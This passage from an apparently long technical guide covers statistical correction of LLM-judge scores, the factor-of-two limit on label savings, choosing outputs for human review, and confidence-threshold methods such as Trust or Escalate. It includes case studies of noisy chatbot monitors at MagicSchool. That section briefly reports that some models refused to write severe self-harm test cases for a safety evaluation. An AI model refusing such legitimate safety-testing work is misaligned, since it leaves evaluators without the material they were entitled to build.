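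*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) tests a procedure for finding which of two systems people prefer. People label outputs in batches and stop once the difference between the two systems is significant. The procedure needed about half the usual annotations and reached the same outcome as a full human evaluation in 95% of cases. That saving isn't comparable with the others, because stopping early on easy pairs would save labels even without an automated metric. The study gives stronger evidence that uncorrected metrics can mislead. On their own, the metrics matched the human outcome for only about half of the pairs. In about 30%, they showed a difference that the human ratings did not, and in 10% to 20% they scored the wrong system higher.

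For LLM judges, Arawjo averaged the scores of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on essays by students learning English. After correction, 30 human labels per essay topic were worth about 47. Fiedler doesn't report a saving, but the published intervals imply one. With about 430 labelled maths answers from each of two models, and the newer Gemma 4 31B as the judge, PPI++ gave 95% intervals about 7 points wide. The labels alone would have given intervals about 8.3 points wide, so PPI++ made each model's 430 labels worth roughly 570 to 630.

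| Study | Automated scorer | Gain | Equivalent increase in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | ROUGE and similar metrics | 7–13% lower cost | 8–15% |
| Saldías and colleagues | Translation metrics, with sampling by document | Up to 20% lower error | Up to 56% |
| Deriu and colleagues | Metrics for chat, summaries and translation | Half the labels, same outcome in 95% of cases | About 100%, partly from early stopping |
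| Arawjo | Six LLM judges, averaged | 30 labels worth 47 | 57% |
| Fiedler | Gemma 4 31B | Intervals of 7 points, not 8.3 | 33–46% |

The two sets of LLM judges would therefore save between a quarter and just over a third of the labels. That is much more than ROUGE would save, but people would still have to do most of the labelling. Two cases are little evidence, and none of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

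### The factor-of-two limit

A stronger judge might save more labelling, but the saving is limited when the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that the judge's scores can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many scores the evaluator collects.

The theorem applies when people and the judge both give pass/fail verdicts, the evaluator labels a random sample chosen in advance, and the estimate is unbiased. It treats the judge as a black box, so the evaluator cannot use other information about the outputs. The judge must also agree with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model produces acceptable outputs. This last condition represents a judge that is no better than the model. On a task with two possible answers, for example,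 the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels equals its own accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have, to show that no method beats PPI++ with the best weight. With the judge's verdicts added, each human label can therefore be worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They then show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the limit is 2.

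The shop's numbers help to explain the second step. For pass/fail verdicts, ρ² is the product of two differences. One is Youden's J, here 0.55. The other is how much likelier an answer is to be acceptable if the judge passes it than if the judge fails it, here 90.5% − 25% = 65.5 percentage points. Their product is 0.36. Now suppose a judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds. It would do at least as well by passing everything, so at least half of the answers it fails must be acceptable. An answer that it passes is acceptable at most 100% of the time, so the difference is at most 50 points. Since J is at most 1, ρ² is at most 0.5. (Requiring agreement of at least half excludes judges whose verdicts are mostly backwards.)

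The shop's judge is above the threshold because it agrees with the panel on 88% of answers, while the model succeeds on 80%. A more general version of the theorem sets the limit at 2 divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's. The judge makes 1,200 mistakes and the model makes 2,000, a ratio of 0.6, so the limit is 3.3. The actual figure is only 1.56, even with unlimited scores.

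The judge would become less useful if the shop improved its model. If 95% of the 10,000 answers were acceptable and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would catch 300 of the 500 bad answers and wrongly fail 475 good ones. Its agreement would rise to 93%, but that is now below the model's 95% success rate. ρ² would fall to 0.20, and each human label would be worth at most 1.25 labels used without the judge. Even a highly capable judge can therefore reach the limit on an easy task, because the model rarely fails.

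Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings for judges such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. With pass/fail verdicts, the savings factor was always below two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even in some cases where the judge was the stronger model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models the evaluator uses.

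Without a correction, using a judge to score models stronger than itself can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 84 right and 4 more, and model B gets the same 84 right and 10 more. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the key counts it as correct. Model A shares 12 wrong answers with the judge and scores 96, while model B shares 6 and scores 90, although B is better. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU as the key, the order of ten leading models changed substantially.

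An evaluator can exceed the limit if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose what to label as they go. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes one that checks whether a model update has made things worse. It runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and uses human labels only where they disagree, since the other cases can't change the difference between them. An LLM judge can help pick which disagreements people label. A biased judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement keeps a minimum chance of selection. The method probably works best for outputs such as categories or short answers, because two long answers rarely match.

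### Reusing labels across models

Reusing an old model's labels to correct a new model's score with Rogan–Gladen seems to offer a larger saving. Fiedler tested this with two small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. He treated Qwen 2.5 7B as the old model, whose answers already had labels, and Gemma 3 12B as the new model, whose answers had none. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The test's answer key supplied the true labels.

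On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
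| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared labels made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models, so it counted the rejections of Gemma's correct answers as evidence of low accuracy. Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers. With Qwen's specificity of 0.395 and J of 0.382, the corrected figure is (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.382, or about 25%, whereas Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

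PPI++ favoured the right model but overstated its lead about threefold. PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight, so these estimates depend mostly on the labelled questions, which may have suited Gemma by chance. Both judges used the same labelled questions, so one unlucky sample probably explains both overestimates.

Fiedler proposes that evaluators estimate J for each model, because a low J makes any correction unstable, and report the difference in J between the models with a confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the models should not share labels. These diagnostics would have given clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

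They showed no such problem in maths. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, and with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. The interval for the difference included zero, but shared labels still put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. One reason is that J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70 on a rival model, instead of 0.95 and 0.60. J is 0.55 in both cases. If 80% of the rival's answers are acceptable, the judge passes 74% of them, and correcting this with the shop's error rates gives (0.74 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 62%, instead of the true 80%. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

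A judge's errors can also cancel out in a comparison of two models' raw scores. On law questions, Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The difference between the models was almost exactly right, but an evaluator who therefore trusted the scores themselves would overestimate each model's accuracy by about 39 percentage points.

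All of these checks need labels for outputs from both models, which removes most of the immediate saving. Sharing labels makes more sense when an evaluator tests the same models repeatedly and has already found that the judge's errors on them are stable, though even then a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

### False findings from validated judges

An LLM judge can mislead even after careful validation. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay on a five-point scale, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics. Arawjo then imagined a researcher who didn't have those scores and averaged six LLM judges instead. The researcher checked the judges against the average of two human ratings for each of 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The judges' weighted kappa was 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement"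 on a common scale.

A significance test on the raw judge scores then found a difference between topics, with a p-value of 0.00019. Essays on distance learning appeared to be 0.17 points worse than those on positive attitudes. The judges had scored some topics slightly more generously than others, and there were enough essays to make that small bias look like a real effect. With the PPI correction, the p-value rose to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays to label, and the corrected tests produced a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as tests on the human labels alone.

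Arawjo's example shows that a study can use random sampling, several judges and a respectable kappa and still produce a false finding. It doesn't show how often published findings are false, because Arawjo chose topics with nearly equal human scores.

In Arawjo's simulations, which cover many kinds of bias, false positives for ratings on a five-point scale were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa. The false-positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but one scenario with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%. That figure depends on the size of the simulated bias, so it isn't an estimate for a typical judge. The corrected tests kept the false-positive rate close to 5% when the labelled outputs were a random sample.

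Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another example with invented data, a change to a system's instructions made its writing plainer and better but also shorter, and the judge favoured long answers, so the raw scores showed no difference. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate showed an improvement of 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true 1.5. But over 60 random repetitions, the correction changed the conclusion only about 63% of the time, so 15 labels would often be too few.

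Arawjo's thresholds for a useful judge come from the same simulations. At a ρ² of 0.4, each corrected label was worth 1.57 ordinary ones on average and 1.36 in the worst case. At 0.6, it was worth about 2.3. At 0.2, the worst case was 1.06, which would rarely justify the extra work. Under the factor-of-two limit, a pass/fail judge that is no better than the model it judges can't have a ρ² above 0.5, and it needs at least 0.4 to be clearly worthwhile, so the useful range is narrow.

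### Choosing the number of labels

The evaluator should start from the decision that the result will inform. If the shop will keep its model as long as at least 75% of answers are acceptable, and expects about 80%, a margin of error of three points is enough. With human labels alone, the required number is

*n* = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 / margin)²,

where *p* is the expected share of acceptable answers. For the shop, this gives 0.16 × (1.96 / 0.03)² = 683. If the shop has far more scores than labels, it can multiply the result by about 1 − ρ² to allow for the judge. The table uses the exact formula for 10,000 scored answers, with results rounded to the nearest ten.

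| Margin of error | No judge | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.4 | ρ² = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 points | 680 | 550 | 420 | 280 |
| 2 points | 1,540 | 1,260 | 980 | 670 |

The evaluator has to guess ρ² before collecting the labels, either from a similar judge or from a small pilot. A small pilot contains few bad answers, so it is safer to plan for a lower value than the pilot gives. With its actual ρ² of 0.36, the shop needs about 450 labels and saves about 230. At $1 per label, the saving would cover a judge that costs $10 or even $150 to run on 10,000 answers, but perhaps not the staff time to build and test one for a single evaluation.

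Comparing two models takes more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85%, the shop would need about 900 labels for each model without a judge, or about 600 with one. It can reduce both numbers by having people label the two models' answers to the same questions, because some questions are hard for both.

Arawjo's minimum of 30 labels for each system is too few for any of the margins in the table. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 outputs, the correction also finds no errors, although the true error rate could still be around 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed defect, and disclosing them.

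A team with a fixed budget must also choose between labelling more outputs and getting several opinions on each. If the goal is an average rating, then by Chaganty and colleagues' variance formula it is better to label new outputs, because that reduces the noise from both differences between outputs and disagreement between reviewers. This doesn't work for pass/fail labels if the standard is a panel's majority verdict. A single reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time on both good and bad answers would pass 74% of outputs when the panel would pass 80%, and more labels from that reviewer would not remove the error.

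After collecting the labels, the evaluator should recalculate ρ² and the margin of error, and collect another random batch if the margin is still too wide. Checking after every batch and stopping as soon as one model looks significantly better is risky, because each check is another chance for a false positive. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of labels in advance or by using confidence intervals that stay valid no matter how often the evaluator checks them, as *Pay Only for Disagreement* does.

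Evaluators also have to repeat the calculation for any group of outputs that needs its own figure. If 2% of the shop's answers are about fixing furniture to a wall, a random sample of 400 would contain about eight of them. That is far too few to show whether those answers are safe, so the shop would have to sample them separately.

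## Choosing which outputs people review

A random sample of 400 answers measures the furniture shop's quality well but contains only about 80 of the day's 2,000 bad answers. To find more, the shop has to target its reviews. An answer can be sent to a reviewer because it failed an automated check, because the judge's verdict was uncertain, because a mistake would have serious consequences, or because it was drawn at random. Most evaluators need more than one of these selection methods, since each misses errors that another would catch.

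### Failed checks, high stakes and random audits

Choosing the outputs that fail automated checks takes the least extra work, because the checks run anyway. Evaluators can also run the checks that need the least computation first. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes small programs that vote on which of two responses is better. When the programs abstain or disagree, the pair goes to an LLM judge, and a person could review the pairs that the judge can't settle.

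A check only finds faults that somebody thought to check for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews the first 15 incidents in a live AI agent system and finds that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them. Twelve involved a kind of fault that no check had ever covered. The checks that the team added afterwards would mostly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases, so checks work much better for old faults than for new ones.

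Repeating the same automated checks can still leave many defects undetected. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), 57 of 110 defective pieces of code passed twenty automated readings by three families of models without being flagged. Some of these defects may still have been detectable, since a defect with a 5% chance of detection per reading would escape twenty independent readings 36% of the time. With forty readings and six model families, the number that went unflagged fell to 32. In about three quarters of those, the specification hadn't settled what the code should do, so a person needed to fix the specification before any person or model could judge the code.

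People review high-stakes outputs whatever the automated judge's verdict. For example, an employee might read every answer about fixing a wardrobe to the wall. The weak point is the filter that selects these answers. A search for "wardrobe" would miss the answer to a customer who asks whether "the tall one" is safe with a toddler in the house.

Random audits find faults that nobody foresaw, including faults in the other ways of choosing outputs. Netflix's weekly sample did this by including explanations that its judges had passed at once. But a random audit finds bad outputs only as often as they occur.

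### How base rates change the queue

The same judge produces very different review queues depending on how common bad answers are. The table shows this for 10,000 answers and the shop's judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60.

| | 20% of answers bad | 1% of answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flags | 1,600 | 555 |
| Bad answers among them | 1,200 (75%) | 60 (11%) |
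| Answers the judge passes | 8,400 | 9,445 |
| Bad answers among them | 800 (9.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |

If the shop improves its model until only 1% of its answers are bad, reviewers will read about eight good flagged answers for every bad one, even though the judge hasn't changed. They may then start approving flagged answers without checking them carefully.

Auditing the passed answers also becomes harder. With 20% bad, a random audit of 200 passed answers would find about 19 bad ones. With 1% bad, the chance of finding none is

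(1 − 40/9,445)^200 = 0.43.

An audit of that size would therefore find no bad answers 43% of the time, even if there were about 140 among those the judge passed. The shop would need to audit about 700 passed answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. It could also audit 200 a day for five days, which would reduce the chance of finding none to about 1.4%, as long as the model, the judge and the customers' questions stay much the same.

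Reviewing answers that passed the automated check in order to fix them is also harder to justify when errors are rare. If 20% of all answers are bad, this review is worthwhile when a missed defect costs more than 10.5 times as much as a review. If 1% are bad, the threshold rises to 236 times. At the lower rate, the shop should keep individual review for the few topics where a mistake could hurt someone, and use random audits mainly to check that the error rate is still low.

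Labels from flagged answers can't also be used to estimate overall quality, though reusing them would save money. Suppose reviewers read all 1,600 flagged answers and confirm that 1,200 are bad. The shop then knows that at least 12% of the day's answers are bad, but not how many of the other 8,400 are. A judge with a specificity of 0.60 would have missed 800 bad answers, while one with a specificity of 0.90 would have missed 133, and the flagged answers could look the same in both cases. These labels can also mislead the shop about changes over time. If an update makes the judge more lenient, reviewers will confirm fewer bad answers and the model will seem to have improved.

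Adding a random audit of the passed answers solves this. If reviewers find that 9.5% of 200 passed answers are bad, the shop can weight the two groups by their sizes:

0.16 × 75% + 0.84 × 9.5% = 20%.

The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, and all of it comes from the passed answers, because reviewers read every flagged one.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) illustrates the limits of a small audit. To check details that a model had extracted from clinical trial plans, two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24. The study concludes that the data are about as accurate as if two people had labelled everything, but finding no errors in 24 random items is compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. Reviewing both low-confidence and random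 items was a good design, but the random sample needed to be larger.

### Low confidence

An LLM judge's confidence can be estimated from the probability it assigns to its verdict, from how often repeated runs agree, or by asking it to rate its confidence numerically. Sending the least confident verdicts to a better judge can improve accuracy. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests a judge called Jev on a multilingual knowledge benchmark. Passing the roughly 10% of cases where Jev was least confident to a GPT model raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7%, while passing a random 10% raised it only to 90.2%. The advantage over random selection was smaller on the other two tasks.

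A review queue made up of low-confidence outputs misses errors that the model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies this problem in models that answer questions about financial documents. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict which answers were wrong. For models that tended to be overconfident, a queue based on the probe caught more errors than any queue based on the models' visible outputs, whether people could review 10% or 30% of the answers. The probe did no better for Llama 3.1 8B, whose outputs already showed its uncertainty well. Using a probe also requires access to a model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer.

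Asking an LLM judge how confident it is seems to be the worst way to choose outputs for review. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the loading, but 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost perfect. Sending the cases with the lowest stated confidence to an expert worked no better than picking cases at random.

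Confidence scores can be useful for stratifying a sample even when they are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) finds that models' reports of their own confidence were badly calibrated on two knowledge tests, but that stratified sampling by confidence still gave estimates of overall accuracy with little bias.

### Trust or Escalate, step by step

An evaluator who uses a judge's confidence scores still has to choose a threshold for accepting its verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose one that puts a known limit on the judge's errors. The judge predicts which of two outputs people would prefer, and the method accepts the verdict if the judge's confidence meets the threshold and otherwise passes the pair on.

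The judge first needs a confidence score. A model's own probability for its choice is usually too high, so the researchers use what they call simulated annotators. They show the model a few choices that one annotator made on other pairs and ask it to predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the probabilities. If five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.74, the average.

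With GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions, this method cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10. The gap still fell to 0.11 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with random ones, so most of the gain doesn't come from imitating real people. It seems to come from asking several times with different examples.

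The next step is to set the confidence threshold. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%, and the largest acceptable risk of exceeding it, say also 10%. The method then tests thresholds on about 500 pairs that people have labelled, starting with the strictest. Suppose the judge's confidence is above 0.90 on 200 of the pairs, and it disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed rate is 6%, but the method allows for chance by using an upper confidence bound, which here is 8.8%. That is below 10%, so the method tries a lower threshold. At 0.85, 260 pairs qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 21 of them. The observed rate is 8.1%, but the upper bound is 10.7%, so the method stops and keeps 0.90.

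The last step is a cascade, in which cheaper judges go first. Mistral 7B, a small model, judges every pair. GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral's confidence is too low, and GPT-4 judges those that GPT-3.5 also leaves undecided. The method sets each judge's confidence threshold using only the labelled pairs that earlier judges left undecided. It allots each of the three judges a third of the 10% risk, so the risk for the whole cascade stays within 10%. If GPT-4 also leaves a pair undecided, the pair gets no automated verdict and can go to a person.

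On summaries of forum posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade judged 55.7% of the pairs. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% the method guarantees. GPT-4 alone met the target in only 47.5% of splits when the researchers set its threshold from the observed error rate without allowing for sampling error. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. The cascade met an 85% target while judging 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgments.

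The savings depend on how many annotators the evaluator simulates. With five, the cascade on Chatbot Arena cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4, and the share of pairs it judged fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. Most evaluators should probably start with one simulated annotator.

### What the guarantee covers

The judges are guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, to agree with the human majority on at least the target share of the pairs they accept. The probability comes from the random choice of calibration pairs, so an evaluator who sets up the cascade once has at most a 10% risk of getting thresholds that miss the target.

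The guarantee doesn't cover the pairs that the judges decline, which were 44% of the forum summaries. People also disagree more about declined pairs. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on these pairs, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. A single reviewer is therefore a weak replacement for the judge on declined pairs, and the evaluator should assign several. Like flagged answers, the accepted pairs aren't a random sample, so a win rate based on them alone can be wrong.

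Agreement is also an average over all the accepted verdicts, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the shop accepts every pass from its judge and sends every failure to a person. The judge's passes match the panel's verdicts 90.5% of the time, so the shop meets a 90% target while letting through all 800 defects the judge missed. If only 1% of the answers were bad, the shop could meet a 99% target by passing everything unread. An evaluator concerned about missed defects should limit the share of bad outputs that get through, and needs enough labelled bad outputs to test that limit.

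The guarantee also requires new outputs to resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of models and judging answers from another. The cascade judged fewer pairs but still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits. However, all the pairs came from the same website. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested a larger change by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, for tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a harsh test because the models' error rates on the new data were above the target to begin with, but a shop that launches a new product range could easily face something similar.

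### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use labelled examples to turn any score, even a poorly calibrated one, into a decision rule with a limit on its errors. They require the labelled examples and the new outputs to be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which came first.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to comparisons of two answers. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that it prefers a given answer. If the judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The method treats this as close to a coin toss, although each verdict alone looks fairly confident. It then picks the loosest threshold at which the number of judge errors on the calibration set, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of accepted pairs.

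In the earlier example with 260 accepted pairs, this rule allows 25 errors and the judge made 21, so SCOPE would accept a threshold that Trust or Escalate rejects. SCOPE is less strict because it guarantees only that the error rate stays below 10% on average over many calibration sets, and any one set may produce a threshold that is too loose. In its tests, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so the rate for individual calibration sets must often have exceeded 10%. SCOPE suits a team that recalibrates often and cares about the long-run error rate, while the stricter rule is better for a team that calibrates once before a launch. On MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 25% of the verdicts from a small Qwen model and 54% of those from Llama 3.1 70B.

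An automated judge that is unsure can sometimes look up the answer before the case goes to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad let the judge search the web when its confidence is too low, then judge again with a second threshold. Only the cases that remain uncertain would go to people, but the researchers left these out and didn't test the human step. With a target error rate of 20%, the largest judge accepted about 45% of the answers to one set of trivia questions without searching. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs of thresholds and picks the best. The researchers also report a more cautious version that corrects for this selection.

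For ratings on a scale, conformal methods give a range of likely human ratings. In the simplest version, the evaluator measures how far the judge's ratings are from people's ratings and finds the distance that covers 90% of cases. If that distance is 1.2 points and the judge gives a 4 on a five-point scale, the range is 2.8 to 5, so a human rating of 3, 4 or 5 is plausible. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested more flexible versions in which the width varies from one output to another. For GPT-4o mini's ratings of news summaries, also on a five-point scale, one method gave ranges about 0.7 points wide for factual consistency and 2.6 points wide for coherence. The judge's ratings are useful for consistency but give little information about coherence. A team could send an output to a person whenever its range includes both passing and failing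 ratings.

Other variants handle longer lists of responses or more judges. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) narrows several responses to a shortlist that probably contains the one people would prefer, then picks a winner only if it can do so reliably. A reviewer who gets an unresolved case has fewer responses to read. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges and abstains when their combined confidence is too low.

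However clever the method, some cases have to go to people if the judge is worse than the target. Kotte gives the minimum share as

(error rate − target) / (1 − target).

The shop's judge is wrong on 12% of answers. To get that down to 5% among the verdicts it accepts, the shop must refer at least (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 7.4% of the answers to reviewers, or 737 a day. This minimum assumes a perfect confidence score, with which all 737 would be errors. The real number would be much higher. The minimum is still worth calculating before building anything, because a team with time for only 300 reviews a day would then know that it needs a better judge or a looser target.

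### Ignorance and disagreement

An automated judge's confidence can be low because it has too little information to predict how people would rate an output, or because people disagree about the output. More human labels help with the first problem but don't resolve disagreement. Most confidence scores combine both kinds of uncertainty, so experts who review low-confidence outputs may spend much of their time on ones where another opinion would not change the result.

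Lail uses a small statistical model to separate uncertainty caused by expert disagreement from uncertainty caused by too few labels. The judge predicts how experts' labels would split, and the model counts that prediction as a certain number of real labels. Suppose it counts as five, and the judge predicts an even split between "pass" and "fail" for two answers. Nobody has labelled the first answer, while ten experts have labelled the second and split five to five. Both answers look equally uncertain, but one new "pass" would move the estimate for the first from 50% to 58% (3.5 out of 6) and for the second only to 53% (8.5 out of 16), so the next label should go to the first answer.

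Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs that each have labels from 100 people. The model was given between zero and ten of the labels for each pair and chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Choosing by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. However, a much simpler rule, labelling the pairs with the fewest labels first, did almost as well. The difference was too small to matter, so the more elaborate method has not yet shown a meaningful advantage on real data. The judge's ignorance seemed about the same for every pair, which left the model with only the number of existing labels to choose by.

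For now, evaluators can spread labels over uncertain outputs that have few labels, and stop collecting more for an output once several experts have split on it. A stable split is a good reason to clarify the rubric. If the output still needs a verdict, someone with authority has to decide, since more votes won't settle it.

### MagicSchool's noisy queue

Automated judges can fill the human review queue with false alarms, as happened at MagicSchool, which monitors its school chatbots with 21 LLM judges. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a reply that mishandles a safety risk, flatters a student or stops halfway. The judges check conversations afterwards, while a separate system moderates them in real time. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. Another model rechecked these failures and could not confirm 94% of them. After a supplier upgraded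 the model behind the factual accuracy judge, that judge's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the chatbots had not got worse.

In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs and colleagues report three changes to their automated judges. First, they replaced single verdicts with panels of up to five runs of the same model using the same rubric. The runs stop at the first pass, which keeps the cost low. An answer reaches the main queue only if it fails every run, and the system records split verdicts at a lower priority. Second, they chose a model for each judge separately. Third, they softened the rubrics so that a failure had to be clear and, for some judges, had to dominate the reply. For example, the flattery judge used to fail any reply with three phrases of excessive praise close together. Now there must be at least five, the excess must be obvious on a first reading, and the praise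 must crowd out the teaching.

The team measured the results on 2,482 invented situations likely to cause trouble. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were right, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The number of correct flags also rose, which suggests that the team didn't reduce false alarms by missing more real failures. The before and after figures aren't fully comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags, while the team dismissed many of the earlier ones using fixed rules, which may have thrown out some real failures. The team also used the same 2,482 situations to choose the new settings, so precision on new situations is probably lower.

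Flagging an output only when a panel is unanimous can miss many bad outputs. If the shop's judge made independent errors on each run, requiring three failures out of three would cut its 495 false alarms to about one, but it would also catch only 22 of the 100 bad answers, down from 60. Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same errors, so both effects are weaker in practice. For three of MagicSchool's most important judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%, and the team believes the rubric changes did more. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that the opposite rule worked better for judging feedback on 366 incorrect student programs. The judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when even a minority of judges objected gave better results than a majority vote, and a unanimous rule would have let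 through still more invalid feedback. MagicSchool can tolerate missing some bad outputs because its queue informs product changes, but Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using the same rule for real-time moderation.

To check that serious failures still reached the queue, the team built 570 severe cases, between 12 and 79 for each judge. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in the middle of an essay, and the chatbot comments only on the writing. Some models refused to write such examples, so people wrote many of the safety cases. After the changes, the judges caught all 570 cases, whereas one judge had previously caught only 73% of its cases.

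The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the judges detect failures. The team rejected settings for its most important judges if they missed even one severe case, so those judges had to score 100%. For most categories, it also dropped any case on which people and LLM judges disagreed, which removed the failures that a judge was likely to miss. With only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. The test is good for catching a setting that has become far too lenient, but the team reports no random audit of passed messages, which would show how many ordinary failures the judges miss. It used to include random live messages in its tests but stopped because real failures were too rare. The shop has the same problem when only 1% of its answers are bad.

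### Lumivate's silent gate

Lumivate's ordering agent takes food and drink orders by chat for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the agent's automated gate, the final check that decides whether a test conversation passes. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations with simulated customers, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. For example, the agent sometimes failed to place an order after the customer had confirmed it, or lost track of what was in the cart.

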